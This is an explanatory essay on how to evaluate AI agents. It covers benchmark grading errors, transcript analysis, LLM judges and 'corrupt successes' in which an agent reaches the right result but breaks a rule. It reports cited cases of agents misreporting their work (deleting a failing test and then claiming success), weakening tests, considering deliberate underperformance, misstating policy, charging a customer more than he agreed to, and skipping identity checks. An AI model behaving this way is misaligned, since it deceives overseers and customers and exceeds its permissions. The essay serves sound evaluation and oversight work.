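The benchmark's creators sensibly ran each task three times themselves and accepted answers within a range calculated from their results. But the grading became rigid when all three runs gave exactly the same number, because the range then had no width and a rounded answer fell outside it.

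The harness lowered the score more than the grading errors did. Replacing it with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading added the last 17 points. CORE-Bench is now declared solved on its leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. Whether 42% was wrong depends on what the test was for. It badly understated what the model could do. Apart from the grading errors, it was a fairer measure of how the model performed in the original harness, which a company intending to use that harness would have wanted to know.

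Grading errors can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. Anthropic describes tasks from METR in which agents were instructed to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it. Claude models that followed the instruction and stopped at the target failed, while models that ignored it and kept going scored better.

In another of Anthropic's examples, Opus 4.5 was given a flight-booking task in tau2-bench. It found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test's author had expected, but the grader failed it. Anthropic advises grading what an agent produces instead of the path it takes, to avoid penalizing creativity. That advice wouldn't have helped here, because the grader already checked the result, but its criteria didn't allow for this solution. It is also debatable whether the agent should have passed. The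 customer would be pleased, but an airline might reasonably prefer that an agent report the loophole instead of using it.

Agents also fail tasks that they could do but won't. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examines 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks. A pass rate counts all of these as failures, which is right for a customer who wants the job done. But the institute runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, and somebody might get round the refusals.

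Kapoor and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles explain at most that share of the failures, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent would have succeeded without them. On one of the benchmarks, the agent had also met an obstacle in 28% of successful runs.

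### The argument that log analysis is necessary

Several of the same researchers generalized from cases like these in a May 2026 paper, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues). They argue that people draw three conclusions from a benchmark score, and that results alone can't support any of them.

| Conclusion from a high score | Kind of threat | Example |
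|---|---|---|
| The agent has the ability being tested | Internal validity: the score is too high or too low | An agent finds the fix for a bug in the project's record of later changes |
| The ability will be useful in real work | External validity: real conditions differ from the test | Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs stop web agents that are otherwise improving |
| The agent is safe to use | Safety: a good result conceals dangerous behaviour | OpenAI's o3 considers underperforming on purpose, then answers honestly |

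The distinction between the first two depends on the purpose of the test. If a token limit stops an agent halfway through a task, the score understates the model's ability but correctly measures how the agent performs under that limit. That score may not predict how the agent would perform at a company that allows more tokens.

Kirgis and colleagues illustrate their argument with the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, using runs by agents built on 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first used the scores to find tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that the more capable models failed relatively often. After reading some of these runs, they wrote instructions for two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, the judges received the agent's full instructions, the transcript and the expected answer, and decided whether the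 agent or the task was at fault. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed.

- In nine, the expected answer conflicts with the airline's policy. For example, the answer key requires the agent to cancel a booking that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel.
- Eight have ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, who may then book a new flight or cancel the wrong reservation.
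- The other eight have faults in the database, the tools or the grader. One tool for upgrading a seat changes only the price.

When the researchers excluded these tasks, the average pass^5 across the 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They describe this as evidence that the original benchmark missed about half of the agents' ability.

The average doubled, from 20.8% over all 50 tasks to 40.0%, only because Kirgis and colleagues relabelled 25 tasks as invalid and averaged the other 25. They didn't regrade any runs or repair any tasks. These figures imply that the agents averaged 1.6% on the 25 dropped tasks. Removing the half of a test where agents score close to zero will roughly double the average, whether those tasks are broken or just hard. The 40% is therefore a fair description of how the agents did on the sound tasks, but nobody knows how they would do on repaired versions of the others.

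The diagnosis of the tasks is better supported, because a team at Amazon had separately identified 24 flawed tasks, 20 of which were also on the list of 25. The LLM judges, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, flagged 35 and 33 tasks respectively. Both caught nearly all of the 25, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were on tasks the researchers considered sound.

A second analysis covered the 13 of the 25 remaining tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. An LLM judge looked for runs in which the agent gave in and granted a credit, refund or upgrade that it shouldn't have. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but the GPT-4 Turbo agent was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline with pushy customers would find this very useful to know, but it could learn much of it without transcripts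 by reporting those 13 tasks separately and counting the forbidden refunds in the database.

### Would better tests be enough?

Bad tests caused most of the false verdicts described so far, so one could argue that testers need better tests rather than more inspection of how agents work. Once someone knows about a flaw, testers can often fix it and still check only the result. For example, a grader can accept rounded numbers, and a task can name the function that its tests will import.

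The same is true of some sophisticated shortcuts. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents had to move an entire software project to newer technology. Agents could pass by copying in the old code, which already behaved as the tests required, so the researchers added an audit to verify that the migration took place. Test writers can also build in the do-nothing check from the start. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that ProgramBench, in which agents reconstruct a program from its behaviour, keeps a test only if the real program passes it and a dummy program fails it.

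Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfectly designed benchmark wouldn't need log analysis, but think nobody can design one. As tasks get longer, agents find ways to pass that even careful test writers didn't foresee. SWE-bench Verified supports their view, since three experts had checked each task and at least 82 bad ones still got through. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro also began with software that read the models' attempts and the records of their failures.

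But the second half of that audit supports the objection. The engineers formed their opinions from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at any transcript analysis, and they found 249 broken tasks, compared with 200 in the automated review. This isn't a clean comparison, because they examined only tasks that the software had already flagged. Still, it suggests that a careful person can find many faults by reading the task alone, including several of those in tau-bench, such as answer keys that contradict the policy.

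The reply is also weak because people who search logs can't foresee every shortcut any more than test writers can. A judge with written instructions mostly finds the behaviour those instructions describe. Somebody who reads whole transcripts with no particular question in mind is more likely to find an unexpected trick, but this is slow. Kirgis and colleagues also say that reading a few logs closely is more useful than running more trials. That is plausible for a new test, but they don't measure it.

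Another objection is that finding an unforeseen shortcut may also be a sign of ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict what the agent will do later, and a success that depends on some quirk of the test may not recur. This argument is convincing for leaked answers, which won't be there in real use, but less so for the loophole in the airline's policy, which real customers could also use.

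The argument shows that somebody must read transcripts while a test is new, and again when a new model might approach it differently. It doesn't show that every score needs a fresh analysis, so "necessary" in the paper's title is a little too strong. Testers discover many flaws by reading transcripts, and improving the test keeps those flaws from misleading them again.

### Figures that call for opening transcripts

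A tester who can't read every transcript can start with the scores, as Kirgis and colleagues did. These patterns are all visible before anyone opens one, provided the software records the length and cost of each run.

| Pattern in the figures | Frequent cause | Transcripts to open first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% on a task over many trials | The task or the grader is broken | A few failures, next to the reference solution |
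| Stronger models fail a task that weaker ones pass | The grader punishes something good, such as obeying the instructions | The strongest model's failures |
| A sudden jump in the score | Real progress, a new harness, a leak or a new shortcut | Runs of the tasks that went from failing to passing |
| Passing runs that are unusually short or cheap | The agent found, remembered or guessed the answer | The shortest passes at each task |
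| The do-nothing agent passes | The grader requires too little | Passes by the real agent at those tasks |
| Passes at a task that should be impossible | The model saw the answer in training, or found it during the run | The steps before the agent meets the hidden requirement |
| Many failures at the step or time limit | The limit is too low, or the agent is stuck in a loop | The last steps of those runs |

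The first pattern is evidence of a faulty task only when there are enough trials. Anthropic has something like 100 attempts in mind. The shop makes only five, and an agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will fail all five about one time in six. Before concluding that the task is at fault, the shop should run it another 20 times, because such an agent would fail all 20 less than one time in 1,000.

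A jump in the pass rate is a reason to inspect the runs, but it doesn't by itself mean the new score is wrong. Scores on the Remote Labor Index also rose steeply, and human evaluators had opened the files there. On CORE-Bench, the higher score was the more accurate one. Reading the tasks whose results changed usually reveals the cause quickly, because a leak or a repaired grader tends to affect many of them in the same way.

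The tester can identify which results to distrust by checking which tasks the do-nothing agent passes. If the grader checked only the database, the tester would have to distrust every pass on the shop's refusal tasks, up to 50 of the 184, until someone read what the agent told the customer.

Knowing how many steps the job requires helps when checking short runs. A kettle refund takes four tool calls. A pass with only one would stand out in a list of run lengths, but a pass with three is easy to overlook, and the missing call could be the identity check.

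## When the result is right but the agent broke a rule

Suppose that in one kettle run the refund agent opens the order, issues the refund and only then calls `verify_customer`, which confirms the customer's identity. The refunds table has the one new row it should have, so the run passes. In another run, the agent verifies the customer first, but halfway through the conversation it falsely tells her that the shop refunds leaking kettles for two years. A grader that checks only the closing message and the database passes this run too, because the closing message doesn't repeat the claim.

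Both runs are *corrupt successes*, in which the agent reaches the right outcome but breaks a rule it had to follow. A corrupt success differs from a false pass, such as copying a leaked answer, because the agent did the task. The customer was owed $60 and got it. The harm may come later, if the next caller is an impostor or this customer asks for a refund on an 18-month-old kettle.

### Six conditions besides the right result

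In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often agents on tau-bench reach the right result but break a rule. They tested agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks, with four trials per task and GPT-4.1 playing the customers. GPT-5 also served as the judge, reading the transcripts alongside the policy and the expected solution to check six conditions.

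- *Policy compliance*: the agent's actions obeyed the written policy.
- *Policy faithfulness*: what the agent told the customer about the policy was in the policy.
- *Execution consistency*: the agent's claims about what it had done matched its tool calls.
- *Data faithfulness*: the prices, dates and other details it gave matched the tool replies.
- *Intent adherence*: the agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
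- *Question fulfilment*: the agent answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

The late identity check violates the first condition and the invented two-year rule violates the second. The gated score of a run is

U′ = U × I<sub>pc</sub> × I<sub>pf</sub> × I<sub>ec</sub> × I<sub>df</sub> × I<sub>intent</sub> × I<sub>qf</sub>

U is 1 if the run passes the benchmark's own test and 0 if it fails. The other factors stand for the six conditions in the order above, and each is 1 if the agent met that condition and 0 if it didn't. Breaching any one condition therefore makes the score 0.

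| Domain and model | Pass rate | Gated pass rate | Corrupt share of passes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
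| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the passes were corrupt, meaning the agent got the right result but broke a rule. Even GPT-5 succeeded in all four trials without breaking a rule on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Counting only the passes that followed the rules also changed the ranking. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on the ordinary pass rate, 0.68 to 0.61, but lost on this gated rate, 0.16 to 0.27. A shop that compared only ordinary pass rates would have chosen Mistral, even though it broke rules more often.

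If the refund agent's passes were corrupt as often as GPT-5's, about 50 of its 184 passes would be corrupt, and counting those as failures would lower its pass rate from 92% to 67%. This is only an illustration, because the three models are no longer the newest and the shop's policy is much shorter than an airline's.

The models also tended to break different rules. In the airline runs, GPT-5's most common violation was doing something the policy didn't allow, such as offering unauthorised compensation. Kimi's was misstating the policy, and Mistral's was giving wrong data, including prices and flight details. These violations need different fixes. A developer can program the payment service to block forbidden compensation, but that won't stop an agent from misquoting the policy.

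### Agreed to $69, charged $209

In one of the airline runs, a customer called Omar Rossi asked to move from basic economy to economy. The agent, built on Mistral, estimated the new fare without looking it up and told him the difference was $69. He agreed to pay that from his gift card. The agent made the change, and the system charged the card $209. The run passed because the final database matched what the test's author expected, an upgrade paid for with that card. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found costly mistakes in other airline runs, but those runs counted as failures.

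Cao and colleagues write that the customer left believing he had paid $69, but according to their summary of the transcript, the agent's next message mentioned a "$209 upgrade". They also say the agent understated the old fare as $131 when the booking showed $161. But the new fare was $340 and the charge was $209, a difference of $131, so the system seems to have used the agent's figure. The agent still broke the rule, because the customer never agreed to pay $209. But the example shows how easily even a careful reader can get the details of a transcript wrong.

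In another passing run, a customer claimed to be a Gold member of the airline's loyalty scheme. The agent, built on GPT-5, looked her up and found her listed as "regular", but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The task required the database to stay unchanged, and it did. A colleague who trusted the note could have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to. In a third run, an agent built on Kimi told a customer that his flight left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 11 p.m. The run passed because the agent had booked the right flight.

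Some of the corrupt successes are false passes. One customer wanted business class for three people for less than $1,000 extra. The agent, again built on Mistral, offered it for $474 after presenting the fare for one person as the total for all three. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the change. The correct outcome was to change nothing, so the run passed. With a real customer, the agent would presumably have made the change.

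### How far the judge can be trusted

Cao and colleagues checked the judge's work in three ways. They used code to compare 238 actions that the judge had flagged as unnecessary or forbidden against each task's list of expected actions, which confirmed 215 of the flags. For the other kinds of error, people checked a random sample of 150 verdicts and confirmed 134. The researchers also read all 131 corrupt successes that the judge had found among about 300 passing runs in the airline domain, and confirmed 124. Some false alarms came from differences in wording, such as when an agent wrote "forfeited" instead of the policy's term, "non-refundable".

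False alarms at this rate can't explain the main result. If one in ten of the retail runs that the judge marked as corrupt was actually clean, GPT-5's gated pass rate would rise from 0.58 to 0.60, Kimi's from 0.27 to 0.30 and Mistral's from 0.16 to 0.21. The ranking would stay the same.

Missed violations are a bigger uncertainty. The checks covered only errors the judge had reported, so they don't show how many it overlooked. GPT-5 also judged its own runs as well as its competitors'. If it judged its own runs more leniently, its 27% is too low and its lead over the other two is exaggerated.

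### When most violations are trivial

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that looks for violations without a hand-written list of conditions. A language model extracts rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions and checks transcripts against them. The paper applies AgentPex to 424 transcripts from tau2-bench. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score in 58 runs, and 48 of those (83%) contained at least one violation.

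Most of the violations AgentPex found were minor. It counted 723 across all 140 Claude transcripts. In 449 of these violations, the agent wrote to the customer in the same message in which it called a tool, which its instructions forbid. A customer would hardly notice this, let alone be harmed. In 11, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the calculator tool, as in "$248 + $259 = $507", which is correct. In seven, it made a subjective comment, such as telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". These counts include failed runs, so they don't show how many of the 48 perfect runs had only trivial violations.

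AgentPex also marks agents down for departing from a plan that its model predicts. The agent that commented on the itinerary had correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, but lost marks for not looking them up again afterwards. Checking may be good practice, since tool calls can fail silently, but a predicted step is not a rule the agent was given.

Most of these faults were minor, but one was serious. In seven instances, an agent built on o4-mini changed a customer's account without the required identity check. Agents built on the other two models never did this. Yet o4-mini had the highest overall score from AgentPex, 62.9 out of 100, compared with 62.6 for GPT-4.1 and 57.6 for Claude. A company that relied on the overall score would have chosen o4-mini despite the missed identity checks.

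### Misreported success in real work

Agents also break rules outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude worked around restrictions or took other unintended actions on real websites, with minimal real-world impact.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, the research organisation behind Docent, to find out how common such behaviour is. Somewhat more than half came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers had agreed to share, and the rest were Transluce's own. One behaviour she measured was *overselling*, where an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. In one session, an agent that was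 supposed to update a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then reported "Integration Tests Converted ✅".

Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts. When it rated a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol argued the opposite side and could overturn the verdict. A case was severe if the behaviour was flagrant, such as inventing test results, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat: all cases | SWE-chat: severe | Transluce: all cases | Transluce: severe |
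|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Weakening a test or review without permission | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The 34.7% is a strict count, because it includes misleading claims that the agent later corrected. It also isn't a rate of corrupt success, since nobody had an answer key for these sessions and the work in some of them was unfinished or wrong. The figures depend heavily on the threshold. Transluce found about 19 times as many cases of overselling in SWE-chat as severe ones. The figures also depend on how many rules an agent has to follow. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened review came from one user, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit rules for code review.

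In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including many from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes and misreported its own work in 23%, and some episodes involved both. From February 2025 to April 2026, objections became rarer overall, but objections to these two problems made up a growing share of them.

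In 90.5% of the episodes, the agent only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and in just 11 episodes it did damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents are safe, because where the transcript showed a problem being solved, the agent had usually corrected it only after the developer objected. The refund shop's customers can't provide this protection because they don't see the order of the agent's tool calls. A customer who has received her refund also has no reason to complain that the agent checked her identity too late, so the shop could run the agent for months without a complaint about its most serious fault.

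### Which violations should fail a run

The gated score penalizes every violation equally, a limitation Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Transferring a customer without answering her question lowers a run's score as much as charging her three times what she agreed to.

The score also depends on how many rules there are. AgentPex extracted 104 rules about messages and the order of steps from the airline agent's instructions. If an agent obeyed each rule in 99% of runs, and violations were independent, only 35% of its runs would be free of violations. Splitting one rule into three could make an agent look worse without any change in its behaviour, so AgentPex's 83% can't be compared with Cao and colleagues' 27% to 78%.

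One alternative is to weight the rules. AgentPex takes a weighted average of several scores, then caps it at the lowest score among the checks it treats as critical. But it assigns importance by the type of rule, not by the harm a violation could do. It treats rules about messages as critical, including those on subjective comments and required confirmations. It ranks rules about the order of steps, such as checking identity before changing an account, one level lower.

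Another option is to judge the severity of each violation after it happens, but people find this difficult. When two researchers on Tang's team labelled the same 100 episodes, they agreed on the form of the problem 79% of the time and on the severity of the damage 71% of the time. The LLM judge matched their final labels 84% of the time for form but only 64% of the time for severity.

It is more practical to decide how serious each rule is before running the tests. For the refund agent, the shop might fail any run in which the agent opens an order before checking identity, moves money without the customer's agreement, or tells her something false about her money or her rights. It could count minor violations, such as asking for the postcode twice, and report them separately. If nobody would mind a rule being broken, the shop should probably delete that rule from the agent's instructions.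 Sharma and colleagues suggest that instructions should distinguish mandatory rules from advice, and warn that developers alerted to every small deviation will start ignoring the alerts.

It is appropriate to fail an agent that breaks any rule on the short list of serious ones. An average score would let the agent make up for a skipped identity check by being polite and efficient, which would be unacceptable to a shop.

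The serious rules also have to be clear. In one airline task, a customer asks to add travel insurance to an existing booking. Cao and colleagues say GPT-5 was right to refuse because customers can't add insurance after booking. But when Mistral told the same customer that insurance is available only at the time of booking, they counted it as an invented rule. These verdicts conflict, and if researchers who have studied the policy can contradict themselves about what it says, an LLM judge will too. The remedy is to rewrite the policy.

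### Violations that a wider outcome check can catch

Some violations leave evidence in the outcome that a narrow grader ignores.

| What the refund agent does | Can a wider outcome check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Adds a store credit that the policy forbids | Yes, by comparing all the tables before and after the run |
| Promises a free replacement in its closing message | Yes, by checking the message against the policy |
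| Transfers the customer with a false note about her account | Yes, if the test environment stores the note |
| Opens a stranger's order and reads the address | No, because reading changes nothing |
| Issues the refund before checking identity | No, because the refund row is the same |
| Issues the refund without asking the customer to confirm | No, because her agreement is in the conversation |
| Misstates the policy halfway through the conversation | No, unless it repeats the mistake in the closing message |

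Tau-bench compares the whole database, so most of the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found are kinds that even a good outcome check can't detect. One exception was a passing run in which the agent changed a flight's destination from one New York airport to another, which the policy forbids. If the database matched, the expected answer must have included the forbidden change, so that task needs to be fixed.

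The shop can detect some of the invisible violations by recording more. If `verify_customer` and `issue_refund` each save the time of the call, a query can find refunds that came before the identity check. A log of every order the agent opens would show that it looked up the stranger's address. Both changes store a small part of the trajectory in the database, where code can easily check it. These records don't help with false statements or missing consent, because a grader has to understand the conversation to recognise them.

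## How to inspect trajectories

Any inspection depends on what the software recorded, so the decision about what to keep has to come before the run. For example, a query can find a late identity check only if the software stored the times of the calls. For the refund agent, a usable record has five parts.

| What to keep | What a tester can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received: instructions, tool descriptions and the customer's messages | Whether the agent had been told to verify customers first |
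| Every tool call with its arguments, and the complete reply | Whether `verify_customer` returned a match or an error |
| Every change to the database, linked to the call that made it | Which call issued a second refund |
| Every grader's verdict, with the criterion and the explanation | Why the run passed or failed |
| Versions, times, token counts and limits | Whether the run stopped because it ran out of steps |

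Shortening tool replies to save space is risky. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an automated reviewer that had to approve an agent's changes to a shop's orders. It rejected one legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The tool's reply gave the order's status at character 950, but the software had cut off every message at character 800.

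The model's inputs matter because they can affect its behaviour. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) mention in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour, contained a folder path with the word "benchmark". This revealed to the model that it was being evaluated, and researchers noticed only later.

### Choosing the question first

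"Does the agent handle refunds properly?" is too vague to answer from transcripts. A much better question is "In how many of the 184 passing runs did the agent open an order before `verify_customer` returned a match?", because it names something a person or program can look for and the set of runs to search. Dubois and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several other organisations, recommend narrowing questions this way in their guide. Its seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner (any automated method of finding a pattern in logs), validate it and use the results.

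The tester should settle the definitions before counting. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, warn that using language models to analyse transcripts involves many defensible choices, such as which model to use, what instructions to give it and whether to judge single tool calls or longer stretches. A tester who makes these choices after seeing the results can easily end up with the combination that gives the most striking number. But a tester who hasn't read any transcripts doesn't know what to ask. A reasonable compromise is to explore one batch of transcripts, write down the question and definitions, and then count on another batch.

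*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) sorts the checks on a benchmark by whether transcripts help. The tester can do some of these checks without transcripts, such as establishing whether a reference solution exists.

Once the question is clear, the tester can choose among four methods. From cheapest to most expensive per run, they are coded rules, comparison with a reference path, LLM judges and human reading.

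### Coded rules on tool calls

A coded rule is a short program that reads the stored tool calls. The shop's most important one might be:

*Before every call to `get_order`, a call to `verify_customer` in the same run must have returned a match for the account that owns the order.*

The rule's exact wording matters. If it required only a call to `verify_customer`, an agent could pass even when the verification failed. If it didn't mention the account, an agent could pass after verifying a caller's identity and then telling her about a neighbour's order. The program can check all 200 runs almost instantly and will give the same answer every time. Before relying on it, the shop should try it on a few transcripts edited to break the rule.

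A simple count can show whether agents follow instructions. In its hacking exercises, the AI Security Institute told agents to call a tool in every turn, but two of them did so in fewer than half of their turns.

Coded rules work only for behaviour that leaves a recognisable mark. Dubois and colleagues suspected that agents were refusing some hacking tasks, so they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different words. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, has 210 rules about forbidden behaviour. Code enforces 76 of them. The other 134 require a judgement about the transcript, and the benchmark doesn't score them.

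### Comparison with a reference path

A tester can write down the ideal sequence of tool calls, instead of separate rules, and measure how closely each run follows it. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines five such measures.

- *Exact match* is 1 if the agent made the same calls as the reference in the same order, with nothing added, and 0 otherwise.
- *In-order match* is 1 if all the reference calls appear in the right order, even with extra calls among them.
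- *Any-order match* is 1 if all the reference calls appear, in any order, with or without extra calls.
- *Precision* is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference.
- *Recall* is the share of the reference calls that the agent made.

For the kettle refund, the reference path is to verify the customer's identity, get the order, check the policy, and issue the refund. The table gives scores for six possible runs, all of which end with the correct refund. The last column shows whether the agent verified the customer before opening the order.

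| Calls, in order | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Precision | Recall | Verified first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify, order, policy, refund | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| verify, policy, order, refund | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| order, verify, policy, order, refund | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **No** |
| order, verify, order, policy, refund | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **No** |
| verify, order, refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | Yes |
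| order, policy, refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | **No** |

Each of the five measures gives the same score to a harmless run and to one that breaks the shop's most serious rule. In the harmless run, the agent reads the policy before it opens the order. In the other, it opens the order before it knows who is asking, then opens it again after checking the policy. In-order match even scores another rule-breaking run (order, verify, order, policy, refund) above the harmless one, because the agent goes on to make all the reference calls in the right order. Checking the single rule "verify before opening an order" separates the good runs from the bad ones every time.

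Recall gives every step equal weight, so skipping the identity check lowers the agent's score by a quarter, and so does skipping the policy lookup. An agent with high recall can therefore still miss a crucial step, although Sigler and Nardini (2025) write in *Introducing agent evaluation in Vertex AI Gen AI evaluation service* that this is unlikely.

The comparison also has to include the arguments of each call. In one of Google Cloud's sample pairs, the reference trajectory turns off `device_2` and the agent turns off `device_3`. A measure that compared only tool names would give that agent a perfect score. It would do the same for an agent that refunded order 4471 instead of 4417.

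Anthropic prefers grading results to grading paths. It has found tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches the designers didn't anticipate. In its refund example, the tool calls can come in any order, so an agent that verified the customer after paying her would pass that part of the test.

Requiring a fixed sequence is justified when the agent has a duty to follow it, or when a mistake can't be undone. For example, an agent should check identity before disclosing information, get consent before charging a customer, and make a backup before deleting data. Even then, it is better to constrain only the pairs of steps whose sequence matters. The shop might require the agent to verify the customer before opening the order, and to read both the order and the policy before issuing the refund. Of the 24 possible sequences of these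 four calls, three meet the requirements, but exact match would accept only one.

Path measures are more useful for noticing change. If 90% of kettle runs matched the reference exactly last month and 40% do now, the agent is working differently. The new way may be fine, but somebody should find out why it changed.

### A judge that agrees with itself

Testers can't use rules about tool calls to check whether the agent misquoted the policy or whether the customer agreed to a charge, so they usually give the transcript to an LLM judge.

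In November 2026, Im published a study comparing model judges with other graders on tau2-bench. He ran agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 90 airline and retail tasks, for 2,160 runs in total. A GPT-4.1 mini judge read each transcript twice, without seeing the policy or the expected answer, and gave an overall verdict of pass or fail each time. Its two verdicts matched each other 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs.

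Nearly all the disagreement was in one direction. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed. A judge that passed every run without reading it would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, and would always have given the same verdict when grading a run again.

The benchmark can be wrong too, so two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict. The judge had passed all 11 runs in which they found that the agent changed the database when the policy forbade any change, for example by cancelling a booking that the customer wasn't entitled to cancel.

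Im also tried a simple rule that doesn't use a language model. It fails a run if the task calls for a change to the database and the agent made none, or if the agent made a change when the task called for none. The table compares these graders with stronger judges, all of which read complete transcripts. The agreement figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

| Grader | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
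|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

Giving the small model the policy made almost no difference, but GPT-5.6 Sol went from being a fairly balanced judge to failing most of the good runs when it was given the policy.

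### What eleven cases support

The rule was bound to catch all 11 runs with forbidden changes, because a run counted among them only if the agent had made a change where the task expected none, which is what the rule checks. Applying the rule also requires the answer key, which the judges didn't have, to establish whether a change was expected. A shop can supply that fact for its test tasks, but for a live request it would first have to work out whether a refund was due.

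The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, does better in a broader comparison. People considered the agent's decision about changing data wrong in 53 of the 120 runs. The rule caught 24 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy, caught 34. In most of the runs the rule missed, the agent was supposed to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also produced more false fails than the rule.

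Eleven cases are also too few to estimate detection rates precisely. GPT-5.6 Sol caught five of them without the policy, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 72%. The small judge that missed all 11 could still have a true rate of up to 24%. These ranges assume independent cases, and some of the 11 may be repeats of the same task. The evidence that the small judge is too lenient is much stronger because it also includes the 929 passes.

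Im tested judges from only one company, with one set of instructions that asked for a single verdict on the whole run. Narrower questions might work better. Cao and colleagues gave their judge the expected solution and had it check six specific conditions, and people confirmed most of the violations it reported. Still, judges seem to have particular trouble when the result looks right. Im cites a 2026 study by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the defects in trajectories that ended in a correct answer.

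The shop should therefore use code to test for the identity check and for forbidden refunds, and use the judge only for what code can't test. A good verdict from the judge should never override a failed code test.

### Calibrating a judge against people

The shop has to compare a judge's verdicts with those of people before trusting the judge's counts. Suppose the judge flags 30 of the 184 passing runs as ones where the agent told the customer something false about the policy. Two people read those 30 transcripts, along with 40 drawn at random from the other 154, without knowing which ones the judge flagged. They find false statements in 24 of the 30 flagged transcripts and in 2 of the 40 others.

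The judge's *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, is 24 out of 30, or 80%. If 2 in 40 unflagged runs contain a violation, the judge missed about 8 across all 154 unflagged runs. The best estimate is therefore that 32 runs contain violations. The judge's *recall*, the share of real violations that it flags, is then about 24 out of 32, or 75%. The estimate of 32 is rough because, with only 40 unflagged transcripts read, the number of missed violations could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 25.

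If the shop had checked only the flagged runs, it would have learned nothing about the 8. Overall accuracy would also have been misleading. This judge is correct on 92% of the runs, but a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 83%.

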